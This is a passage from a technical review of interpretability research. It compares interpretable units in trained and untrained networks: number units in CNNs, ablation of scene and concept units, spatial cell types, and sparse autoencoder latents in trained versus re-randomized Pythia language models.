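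Some of the researchers behind the face study also looked for number units in an untrained AlexNet. They first made the untrained network by shuffling the weights of a trained one, according to an abstract in the proceedings of the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020). They later found number units in randomly initialized networks too. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) recount in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* that these researchers concluded object training is not needed for number units to appear.

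Two other studies compared trained and untrained versions of the network that Nasr and colleagues had used. Zhang and Wu drew the untrained network's weights from a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1, and 12.8% of its units were number-selective, compared with 9.6% in the trained network. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) used a uniform distribution scaled to the size of each layer, and images with zero to four dots. They found that 16.91% of units were number-selective before training and 10.47% after.

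### How random sums come to prefer a number

The explanation for number units starts with units whose activity rises or falls with the number of items. Random filters readily produce both kinds, because more dots mean more edges and less empty background. A unit in a later layer that adds a rising and a falling response can peak at an intermediate number, provided at least one of the two responses levels off.

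For example, suppose that as the number of dots increases, unit a's response rises up to four dots and then stays constant, while unit b's falls steadily. A third unit happens to have weights of 2 for a and 1 for b, and a bias of −8.

| Dots | Unit a | Unit b | 2a + b − 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit responds most to four dots and less as the number moves away from four, although the network has no mechanism for counting. With most other weights, one of the two inputs would dominate, and the unit would respond most to the smallest or largest number shown.

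Nasr and Nieder found this bias. In the untrained network, the units' preferred numbers were concentrated at the two ends of the range, while in the trained network they were spread more evenly. The untrained units also responded much more variably, with an average standard error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training. Nasr and Nieder conclude that number units exist without training but are more mature with it. Training on objects reduced the number of units that pass the test but made the remaining ones more consistent.

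Their units for zero may be responding to darkness rather than to number. A picture with no dots is always the same dark image, so no control can give it the same brightness as a picture with dots. In the untrained network, 32.6% of the number units preferred zero, compared with about 20% in the trained one.

### Why number units disappear in larger tests

Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis on the object-trained network with more test images. With 20 images for each combination of number and set, instead of seven, about 2% of the units were number-selective, and with 80 images none were. The share in the untrained network also fell quickly. They conclude that the number units were an artefact of testing tens of thousands of units with only 336 images.

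That conclusion is only partly right. The analysis treats each unit separately, so the number of units in the layer doesn't affect the share that pass by mistake. If the units had no real preferences, about 1% would keep passing however many images the researchers used. A fall to zero means that nearly all the units respond to something that differs between the image sets.

The reason is that the second half of the criterion requires the analysis to find no effect of the image set, which is easy to satisfy with a small sample. Suppose a unit responds 0.3 standard deviations more to one of the three sets than to the others. With seven images per combination, the analysis would miss this difference about 60% of the time, and the unit could pass as number-selective. With 80 images per combination, the analysis would almost never miss it.

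So the original units probably do respond to the number of dots, but also to their size, spacing or shape, as one would expect of random sums of simple image properties. A larger sample therefore tends to yield more face units, which need only show a difference, but fewer number units, which must also show no effect of dot size, spacing or shape.

By contrast, in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count dots, 68.4% of the units were number-selective, and about 60% still were with 100 images per combination. With enough images, then, the test distinguishes a network trained on number from one trained only on objects and from an untrained one. But the learned skill was narrow, as the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied in size by 50% more than in training.

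In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) suspected that dot patterns were the problem, because they are so unlike the photographs used in training. They trained networks of the same basic design on computer-generated pictures of everyday items such as bottles and doughnuts. One network was trained to name the objects, another to report how many there were, and a third to do both. They tested the networks on 16,000 pictures in three sets, one with objects absent from training.

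Number units were still almost absent, making up 0.39% of the units in the network trained only on objects, 0.19% in the one trained on both tasks and 0.05% in the one trained only on number. The two networks trained on number could nevertheless judge the number of objects far better than chance, while the object network could not.

Brandes and colleagues conclude that a network can represent number through the combined activity of many units, none of which prefers one number regardless of appearance. They also report a 2024 finding by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger that units that had seemed selective for number in images of dots were no better than chance at indicating the number of objects in realistic images. Excluding these units made the number easier to decode from the activity of a network trained on objects. This strongly supports the view that simple visual cues drive many of the units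 found with dots.

Brandes and colleagues did not test an untrained network, so their results don't show whether random units would do any worse on realistic pictures. All their percentages are also below 0.98%, the share of units that would pass if none responded to anything. As in the larger tests by Zhang and Wu, the requirement that the image set has no effect probably rejects most units, including ones that respond strongly to number.

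### What happens to early number units during training

Even if early number units reflect simple cues, training might build on them. Mistry and colleagues tested this with a network whose four main layers are named after the brain areas V1, V2, V3 and IPS. The network had already learned to recognize objects, so its early number units come from that training as well as from its initial weights. They then trained it for 50 epochs to report the number of dots in a picture, from one to nine. Accuracy rose from 13.1%, just above the 11% expected from guessing, to 77.0% after one epoch and 99.6% at the end.

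They used the same kind of analysis as Nasr and colleagues to identify number-selective neurons before and after this training. Few of the neurons that were number-selective before training kept their preferred number. The last column of the table counts only neurons that were number-selective both before and after training.

| Layer | Kept their number | Switched to another | No longer selective | Kept their number, among those still selective |
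|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 14.5% | 19% | 66% | 43% |
| V2 | 17.2% | 27% | 56% | 39% |
| V3 | 6.1% | 23% | 71% | 21% |
| IPS | 2.9% | 17% | 80% | 15% |

If training assigned each neuron a new preference at random, about one in nine, or 11%, would keep its old number by chance. In IPS, the last layer, 15% kept theirs, so the early preferences had hardly any influence on the later ones. In V1 and V2 the early preferences clearly influenced the later ones, although the chance level may be higher than 11% if more neurons prefer some numbers than others.

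Some neurons may seem to have lost their number preference only because they also began to respond to the dots' appearance. Mistry and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all neurons that respond to number, whatever else affects them. By this looser definition, 19.7% of neurons kept their preferred number in V1, 33.5% in V2, 25.5% in V3 and 13.6% in IPS. Almost no neurons in IPS stopped responding to number, but 86% switched to a different preferred number.

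Training also made the IPS neurons much more consistent. Mistry and colleagues measured how well a neuron's ranking of the nine numbers agreed across pictures with different dot sizes and layouts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rose from 0.344 to 0.914 in IPS and barely changed in the earlier layers. Random sums of simple cues would produce a preferred number that holds only for some layouts, so this consistency may be a better sign of learning than how many units pass a test.

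Finally, they cut the connections to the network's output from the IPS neurons that had kept their original number. Accuracy stayed at 99.7%. When they disconnected all the others instead, it fell to 25%. They conclude that the early number neurons are not critical for the trained network. But by the stricter definition, only about 0.2% of the layer's roughly 25,000 neurons kept their number. Removing some 50 neurons would probably make little difference whatever they respond to, and with only those 50 connected, accuracy was still more than double what guessing would give.

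## What happens when interpretable units are removed

Researchers test whether a network uses its selective units, such as face units or number units, by removing them, a method called ablation. They hold a unit's activation at a fixed value, usually zero, and measure how the network's answers change. If a network recognizes fewer bedrooms when its bed unit is set to zero, it was using that unit to recognize bedrooms.

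### The units behind one scene class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran this test on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. They labelled the 512 units (channels) of its last convolutional layer with a newer version of Network Dissection. This version marks the top 1% of a unit's activations instead of the top 0.5%, and uses a segmentation network instead of human annotators to outline concepts. The layer had detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

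The researchers set units to zero one at a time, without retraining the network, and recorded how much the accuracy for each scene class fell. Accuracy for a class measures how well the network distinguishes images in that class from all other images, with the two groups weighted equally, so guessing scores 50%. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed units in groups.

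| Units set to zero | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| the other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured these accuracies on separate validation images, so the large drop isn't a result of picking units that happened to matter for those images. Results for other classes were similar. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left its accuracy at 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

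The 20 units also help the network recognize scenes other than ski resorts. The validation set has 100 images per class, or 36,500 in all, so the overall accuracy drop of 0.7 percentage points means about 250 more misclassified images. At most 100 of those can be ski resorts, so at least 150 must come from other classes, as one would expect of units that detect snow and trees.

This experiment first identified the units whose removal did the most damage to performance on a class, then looked at their labels. It shows that the units a class depends on can be interpretable, but not that interpretable units are important. To get closer to the second claim, Bau and colleagues counted how often each unit ranked among the four most important for a class. The 365 classes give 1,460 places in these rankings, an average of nearly three per unit. Units that were important for many classes matched their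 concepts better, measured by IoU, than units that were important for one class or none.

They show this relation in a plot and give no coefficient. Part of it could come from units that are barely active. Setting such a unit to zero changes little, and its strongest responses may not follow any concept. Comparing units with similar average activity would control for this.

The same researchers also removed units chosen by label from a generative adversarial network trained to produce pictures of churches. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by their IoU with trees and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them. This is better evidence that interpretable units matter, because the researchers chose the units by label before measuring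 the effect of removing them, and the effect was specific to the labelled object. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to generating trees.

A change invisible to people can make a network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. Bau and colleagues found that such a change weakened the classifier's snow, mountain, house and tree units and activated its units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those the removal test had identified as important for the correct class or the wrong one. This suggests that the units' importance isn't an artefact of setting them to zero.

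### Why class selectivity predicts so little

Morcos and colleagues had earlier found that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance. They tested three networks: a small one trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and compared the increase in the network's error with the unit's selectivity index. The rank correlation was 0.095 for the digit network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where removing the more selective units tended to increase error less. On ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the others.

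Part of the negative correlation could come from pooling the layers. Early layers are less selective, and removing their units does more damage, which produces a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage are unrelated within each layer. But when Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found that early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and that selectivity and damage were unrelated in later layers.

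Both studies can be right, because a good concept detector need not be class-selective. Suppose a unit responds only to trees, and trees are equally common in half of the scene classes and absent from the rest. If the unit averages 1 for a class with trees and 0 for a class without them, its average over all classes but the top one is about 0.5. Its selectivity index is then (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 0.33, although it detects trees perfectly. The most interpretable units in VGG-16 were important for many classes, so the index may well underrate them. Morcos and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to units selective for features rather than classes.

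The studies also measure damage differently. When researchers average over 1,000 ImageNet classes, a unit that the network needs for only one class can't change overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Gains in one class can also offset losses in another. According to Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, a 2018 study by Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba found that removing class-selective units reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred. Other classes often improved enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Averaging is a weaker explanation for CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes could lower overall accuracy by up to ten points.

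A large drop in accuracy after a unit is removed shows that the network depends on that unit, but the unit may have helped it memorize the training set rather than learn anything general. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. As they removed more units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers also trained 200 networks of the same design on unaltered CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

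### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos argue that removing units from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned to work with those units in place. They instead changed the selectivity during training, with an added term like the one that Ranadive and colleagues later used:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

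The last factor is the class selectivity index averaged over the units of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers left out the output layer because it has to be class-selective for the network to classify inputs. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
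|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | about the same as with no penalty |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | unchanged |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |

ResNet18's accuracy declined when average selectivity fell below about 0.10. This may help explain why a strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training harmed Ranadive and colleagues' ResNet-50. Rewarding selectivity was harmful at every strength Leavitt and Morcos tried, and the strongest reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

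A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over mixtures of units, as happened when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet in 2017. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty removed some selectivity altogether. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Selectivity there may have moved from single units into mixtures, and VGG-16 has most of its object detectors in its last layers.

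So networks can classify images well with little class selectivity in single units, at least for these image collections. This is consistent with the ski resort result, because an ordinary network that relies on its snow unit will fail without it, even if another network could have learned to do without one. Leavitt and Morcos also didn't measure how well units match concepts, so their low-selectivity networks may still contain tree detectors.

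### Place, direction and border units

All the removals described so far are from trained networks. Luo, Mok and Love (2024) also looked at untrained ones in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, to address a question from neuroscience. Rodent brains contain place cells, which are active at particular locations; head-direction cells, which are active when the animal faces a certain way; and border cells, which are active near walls. Many neuroscientists think these cells are the basis of navigation.

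Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory room with a square area in which a simulated animal could move. They recorded 24 views, 15 degrees apart, from each of 289 locations, for a total of 6,936 images. They passed these images through trained and randomly initialized versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The trained versions had learned to recognize objects. They then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. For instance, a direction unit is clearly more active on average for some headings than for others, and a border unit is more active near one of the walls than at the centre.

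Many units in both trained and untrained networks met the criteria, and most responded to a mixture of these properties. Random filters can easily produce such responses. A unit that responds to a bright window on one wall will be more active when the animal faces that wall, which makes it look like a direction unit. If its activity also rises as the window fills more of the view, it will look like a place or border unit too.

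The researchers next trained linear decoders, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of unit activations, to estimate the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall. After training on 30% of the locations, the decoders did better than guessing on the remaining locations, for both trained and untrained networks. Errors were larger with the untrained VGG-16 than with the trained one.

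To test whether the decoders needed the spatial units, Luo and colleagues ranked the units by how strongly they resembled each type of cell, excluded the highest-ranked ones, and trained a new decoder on the rest. The errors barely grew even when they excluded a large share of these units, and excluding the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the original decoder increased the errors more, which confirms that the test can detect a loss. Even then, the decoders could extract some spatial information.

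Three features of this test limit what it shows about whether networks use spatial units. The new decoder can use other units in place of the excluded ones, so the test measures what information remains in the layer, not what the network relied on. Many units have some spatial preference, so many remain after the top ones are excluded. Comparing this with excluding random units may not help, because Luo and colleagues write in a shorter conference version that they drew the random units from the spatial units of the same type. Finally, they appear to have excluded units only from trained networks, so it's unclear whether untrained networks would behave the same way.

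With thousands of units, a small effect is expected. Suppose each of 10,000 units encodes the animal's position with an independent error of 1. Averaging them gives an error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Excluding 100 units raises the error to 0.01005, and excluding 9,000 raises it to only 0.032. Real units share much of their error, but removing some of them still has little effect on any property that many units carry.

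In its published assessment, eLife called the findings of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* important but the direct evidence for its conclusion incomplete. One reviewer objected that decoding position from a large number of weakly tuned units is unsurprising, and thought a stronger test would be to have a network navigate and then remove its spatial units. Luo, Mok and Love replied that they use their networks as a null hypothesis, not as models of the brain, and that researchers should rule it out before giving a cell type a special role. The study works well as a warning about labels, but it is weaker as evidence that spatial units are superfluous, because object recognition never required these networks to represent the animal's location.

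### What a removal test can miss

Redundancy can hide a unit's role even without retraining. Suppose three units respond to lamps, each adds 5 to the score for "living room", and a score of 5 is enough for the network to give that answer. Removing any one of them leaves a score of 10 and doesn't change the answer, so a test that removes one unit at a time would rate all three as useless. Removing all three would reduce the score to 0.

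Real networks have this kind of redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found the same features in several units of one network. After losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers, the network could recover to within four percentage points of its original performance, presumably through retraining. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2018 study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger. Its results matched those of Morcos and colleagues when single units were removed, but showed signs that selectivity helps when many were removed at once.

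Training methods affect redundancy too. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share dropped during training. Two networks can therefore respond differently to removal because of dropout, regardless of what their units detect.

The replacement value also matters. Zero seems a natural choice for a unit that is usually silent, since it indicates that the feature is absent. But if a unit is always active, say between 8 and 12, the later layers have never received a zero from it. The network may then fail because this input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks information. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average value did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that a unit may never take its average value. For example, a unit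 that has the value 10 for 5% of images and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.5. Setting it to zero changes the later layers' input for 5% of images, while setting it to 0.5 changes their input for all images.

Removing units from an untrained network poses a more basic problem, because the network can't do the task to begin with. With random weights, VGG-16 would recognize about 0.27% of scenes correctly, so removing units could not make it noticeably worse. Researchers first have to train a decoder on the network's activations, as Baek and colleagues did with their face units. But then which units matter depends on the decoder, and retraining the decoder after each removal can hide the effect of the removal.

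### A fair test of trained and untrained networks

A fair test would give both networks a task and treat them alike in every other respect. None of these studies makes that comparison for interpretable units, but the parts are all available:

1. Take a trained network and several untrained ones with the same architecture, and freeze each up to the layer under study.
2. Train new upper layers on top of each frozen part, using the same images and the same task. The trained network also gets new upper layers, since its old ones have had far more training.
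3. Score the units on separate images and choose the same number of top-scoring units in each network.
4. Set these units to zero without retraining and measure the accuracy. Do the same for random groups of units with similar average activity.
5. Repeat the removal with retrained upper layers, to see how much of the lost information other units still carry.

The results need a common scale, because the trained network will usually start from a higher accuracy. One option is to divide the extra damage from removing interpretable units by the accuracy that the network had to lose:

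$$D = \frac{A_{random} - A_{interpretable}}{A_{full} - A_{chance}}$$

The numerator compares accuracy after removing random units with accuracy after removing interpretable units. Suppose chance is 50% and the trained network has an accuracy of 80%, which falls to 78% without the random units and 65% without the interpretable ones. D is then 13/30, or 0.43. If the untrained network has an accuracy of 62%, which falls to 61% and 59% after the same removals, its D is 2/12, or 0.17. In this example, the upper layers depend more on interpretable units when training has shaped the layer below. If D were the same for both networks, the dependence could come from the architecture and the new upper layers alone.

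On Places365, upper layers trained on random features might hardly beat guessing, and D would then swing widely with small changes in accuracy. Detecting faces or estimating location would be more suitable tasks, since decoders can do both from untrained networks. The researchers should also compare units with equal IoU scores, because if the trained network's best units score 0.15 and the untrained network's best score 0.05, a difference in D may only reflect better detectors.

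## Trained and random language models

OpenAI's scores for 307,200 GPT-2 neurons all come from a trained model. Heap and colleagues compared trained language models with random ones, but they scored the latents of sparse autoencoders, not neurons. Neither set of scores measures how interpretable individual neurons are in an untrained language model.

Single neurons with random weights would probably score badly, though this is a prediction rather than a measurement. A language model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token, and a random neuron adds these numbers up in random proportions. Pythia, the family of models that Heap and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The few tokens with the largest totals would probably be an arbitrary mixture, such as "record", "Tuesday" and "ack", which no short explanation fits.

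### From neurons to autoencoder latents

Researchers moved to latents because neurons in trained language models are often hard to explain too. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Much of a model's information is also in the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer updates by adding its output, and there is little reason to expect a single number in that list to represent one concept.

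Superposition may cause polysemanticity. Pythia-70M, the smallest model that Heap and colleagues tested, has 512 numbers per token in its residual stream. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore give each of several thousand concepts its own direction, with little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Each number then helps represent many concepts.

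A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, it turns an activation vector x into a longer list c and then rebuilds x from it:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of c is the activity of one latent, and the vector f belonging to that latent is its direction. Training makes the rebuilt vector close to the original while penalizing the total activity:

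$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i c_i$$

Cunningham and colleagues used OpenAI's auto-interpretability method to rate the interpretability of 150 latents per layer in a trained model. The latents scored higher than both the residual stream's axes and random directions in the same space. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. As with the rotated layers of AlexNet, this comparison doesn't show whether the interpretability depends on training.

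Among their first five latents from layer 1, one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for the number 5 scored 0.57, while one for legal terms and court cases scored only 0.19. Five examples are weak evidence, but a latent that follows the spelling of a token may well be easier to predict than one that follows a topic.

A latent found in a language model with random weights is still partly a product of training, because the autoencoder learns its directions from the model's activations. Even if such latents are interpretable, the random model's neurons may not be.

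### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream at different depths of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They covered every layer in the smallest models and every fourth layer in the largest. They did this for five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
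| Step-0 | as drawn before training | as drawn before training |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | new Gaussian values | new Gaussian values |
| Re-randomized, embeddings excluded | trained | new Gaussian values |
| Control | fresh noise each time a token occurs | trained |

The re-randomized weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights, while step-0 weights can differ in size. This difference probably affected the results. The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, most clearly in the total activity of the latents in the larger models.

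The control uses the trained weights, so it is not an untrained model, but its input is inconsistent. The word "record", for example, gets a new, unrelated random vector each time it occurs, so nothing in the model can reliably respond to it. The control shows how the scores look when there is nothing to explain.

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, which is 32,768 for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. It kept only the 32 most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. The autoencoders were trained on 100 million tokens of text.

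Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of each latent and then did the fuzzing task with highlighted tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model rates a correctly highlighted example above a wrongly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### How close the scores are

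In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomized models overlap, while the control stays near chance. Heap and colleagues show the averages only in plots, but publish individual latents from this model with their scores. The table averages these examples for four of the versions, with eight latents per cell, and includes token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a latent responds to.

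| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings excluded | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Over all layers, the trained examples average 0.85 and both sets of random examples average 0.87. The random examples score higher in the later layers, though with eight latents per cell that could be chance. The full samples are larger, but with 100 latents in each, a true difference of 0.03 could easily go undetected, since scores in the trained examples have a standard deviation of about 0.11.

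Individual latents from the random model help explain the high scores. One in layer 16 responds to the word "record" (0.97), one in layer 24 to "vegetables" (0.96), and one in layer 28 to the ampersand (1.00). The explanations correctly describe something the random model does. Heap and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may give a faithful interpretation of a very simple computation. But these latents detect words and symbols that can be found in the input text without a network.

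Some of the high scores, however, belong to latents whose explanations don't match their published examples. One latent in a random model scores 0.946 with an explanation about polite expressions of gratitude, but its five published examples all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". A latent in the trained model scores 0.961 with an explanation about words starting with "Re", but its examples are names such as Kreber and Kreikas. The explanations may fit other examples that Heap and colleagues don't show. Or the judging model, which is given several examples together, may rely on repetition among the highlighted tokens and hardly use the explanation. If so, the task gives high scores to latents that activate consistently on one token, whether or not the explanation is good.

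The result held up when Heap and colleagues changed the set-up. They trained some autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, repeated the smallest model with five random seeds, and varied the number of latents for Pythia-160M. They also trained an autoencoder for Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and only four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. The scores do depend somewhat on the autoencoder's quality, since one trained on only a million tokens did badly in the later layers.

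Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, and the gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues speculate that scores rose because larger autoencoders can have more specific latents. This is plausible, since 32,768 latents are too few to give every token its own and 262,144 are more than enough. But the small autoencoder for Pythia-1B, which had about 4,000 latents, scored about as well as the large ones, so something else about larger models may be responsible.

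### Reconstruction doesn't separate them either

Researchers also judge autoencoders by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) reports an average explained variance of 0.75 for the trained Pythia-70M and 0.71 for a randomized copy that kept the trained embeddings, with autoencoders of the same size and sparsity.

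Another common measure is how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Heap and colleagues point out that this measure makes sense only for a trained model. A random model predicts text very badly with its own activations, so replacing them can hardly make its predictions worse. Lan and colleagues list a cross-entropy value of 1 for the random model and 0.78 to 0.94 for the trained one. If these are the usual scores, on which 1 is perfect, the random model scores higher and the comparison is meaningless.

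When Lan and colleagues matched latents between models, they could use only 2% to 4% of the pairs from their own autoencoders, compared with 20% to 30% from publicly available ones. They attribute the difference to the amount of training text, which was 100 million tokens for their autoencoders and about 8 billion for the public ones. Heap and colleagues' main experiments also used 100 million tokens, so their autoencoders may have missed much of what the trained models had learned, which would make trained and random models look more alike. The repeats with a billion tokens make this less likely but don't rule it out.

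### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected the two kinds of model to yield different latents even if the scores agreed, and they looked for a number that would show it. They took the examples that activate a latent most and added up its activity on each distinct token. If p is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "record" has an entropy of 0. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that divides its activity equally among four tokens has an entropy of 2, and one that divides it equally among sixteen has an entropy of 4. Heap and colleagues publish values below 1 even for very scattered latents, so they presumably divided the entropy by some maximum.

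The entropy of latents rises from layer to layer in the trained models, while latents in the random models activate mostly on single tokens at every layer. In the published Pythia-6.9B examples from layer 16 onwards, every latent from the trained model has an entropy above 0.41, and every latent from the two re-randomized models has an entropy below 0.16. The auto-interpretability scores of these trained and random latents overlap heavily.

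Heap and colleagues found latents with both high entropy and a high score only in the trained model. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the control's latents are as spread out as those in the trained model's later layers because they respond to noise. One latent in the trained model's layer 16 has an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96, and its examples include house numbers in Swiss, Italian and German addresses. Another, in layer 20, has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, and responds to parts of the surnames of actresses such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman. Such latents seem to depend on more than the identity of the current token. In the random models, the more tokens a latent covers, the lower its explanation tends to score.

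The entropy measure also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues found several latents that were active on apostrophes in different contexts, such as one for forms like "I'll" and "they'll" and another for "don't" and "won't". A latent like this would have an entropy near 0, even though distinguishing these contexts takes more than recognizing an apostrophe. Entropy also rises if a latent responds to two unrelated words. Heap and colleagues accept that it isn't a direct measure of abstractness.

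A latent in a trained model may also score low because its explanation is poor. For example, a latent in layer 28 scores 0.71, and Llama's explanation describes it as fragments of words. But all five examples are about the company Procter & Gamble, which a person would see at once. Such latents lower the trained model's average, though they may reflect the most learning. The averages could therefore agree because the random model has simple latents that are easy to explain, while the trained model has complex ones that Llama only partly explains.

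### Whether random layers preserve structure or add it

For latents to be interpretable, the activations need some sparse structure that an autoencoder can find. A random model's layers may preserve sparse structure that is already in the text, or they may create it.

The case for preservation starts from a little algebra. Suppose that each input x is a sum of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer with weights W turns x into

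$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Multiplying the data by a matrix W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the list z unchanged, so it is just as sparse. This is true of almost any matrix, including a random one. For example, if three features lie in a plane and only one is active at a time, the data lie on three lines through the origin. A matrix can turn or stretch these lines, but they remain lines.

Real layers also apply a non-linear function between multiplications, such as replacing negative values with zero, and the algebra doesn't cover that step. Heap and colleagues therefore passed a toy example with three features in two dimensions through a small random network. The arms of the pattern were still visible afterwards and, if anything, fewer points lay between them. This suggested that a random network might sharpen the structure as well as preserve it.

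To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread for comparison. They sent both through a random two-layer network and trained autoencoders on the inputs and on the outputs. The autoencoders could rebuild the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise inputs, but the difference was small for the outputs, so a random network seems to produce fairly sparse activations whatever it receives. They also tried GloVe vectors, a widely used set of trained word embeddings, and these too became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through a random network.

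This result could mean that random layers add sparse structure, but it could also arise because random matrices stretch some directions more than others. In the toy network's first layer, which goes from 256 to 1,024 numbers, the most stretched direction ends up with roughly nine times the variance of the least stretched one, and the second layer makes the imbalance worse. An autoencoder can rebuild such data fairly well by concentrating on the stretched directions, even if the data contain no features. A comparison with noise that has the same imbalance would show how much of the result the imbalance doesn't explain.

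Heap and colleagues leave open whether the language models' layers matter more for preserving the input's sparse structure or for adding to it. Their control favours preservation, at least for the interpretability scores. When they sent noise through many layers, the resulting latents couldn't be explained at all, so any sparse structure the layers add doesn't make latents explainable. But those layers were trained, and Heap and colleagues didn't run noise through a randomized language model. Preservation also fits the latents themselves. Text is extremely sparse, with one token out of 50,000 at each position, and the residual stream carries each token's embedding forward while the layers add to it. This makes it less surprising that an autoencoder can still find a "vegetables" latent in layer 24.

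### Where trained and random models come apart

Heap and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which random models did clearly worse. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, because the gap they found was also widest in small models.

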